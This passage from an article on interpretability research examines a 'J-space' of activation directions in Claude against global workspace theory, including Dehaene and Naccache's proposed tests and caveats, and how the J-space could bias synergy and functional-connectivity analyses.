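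Dehaene and Naccache, who discussed drafts with the team and suggested some of the experiments, think ignition has not yet been fully demonstrated. They propose showing a model images of gradually increasing contrast to see whether the J-space switches on at a threshold while earlier layers respond in proportion. Holding a concept in mind while doing arithmetic reduced the model's performance only moderately, and it is unclear whether the model's limits resemble people's. They also stress that the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, while a transformer's signals flow forward. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude has the theory's whole architecture, and they found no clearly separate modules that compete for entry.

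The J-space may also be relevant to the synergy results. Its leading word tends to stay the same over neighbouring tokens, most strongly in the middle layers. If the norms of the attention heads in those layers are similarly persistent, MMI would give those heads high synergy scores even if they were independent.

The J-space is a set of directions spread over ordinary units, which also matters for functional connectivity. Dehaene and Naccache contrast this with the dedicated long-range neurons they expect in the brain. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activity, so correlations between units mostly reflect the rest. A graph of those correlations could have prominent hubs that play no part in the workspace, or have no hubs even though the workspace exists.
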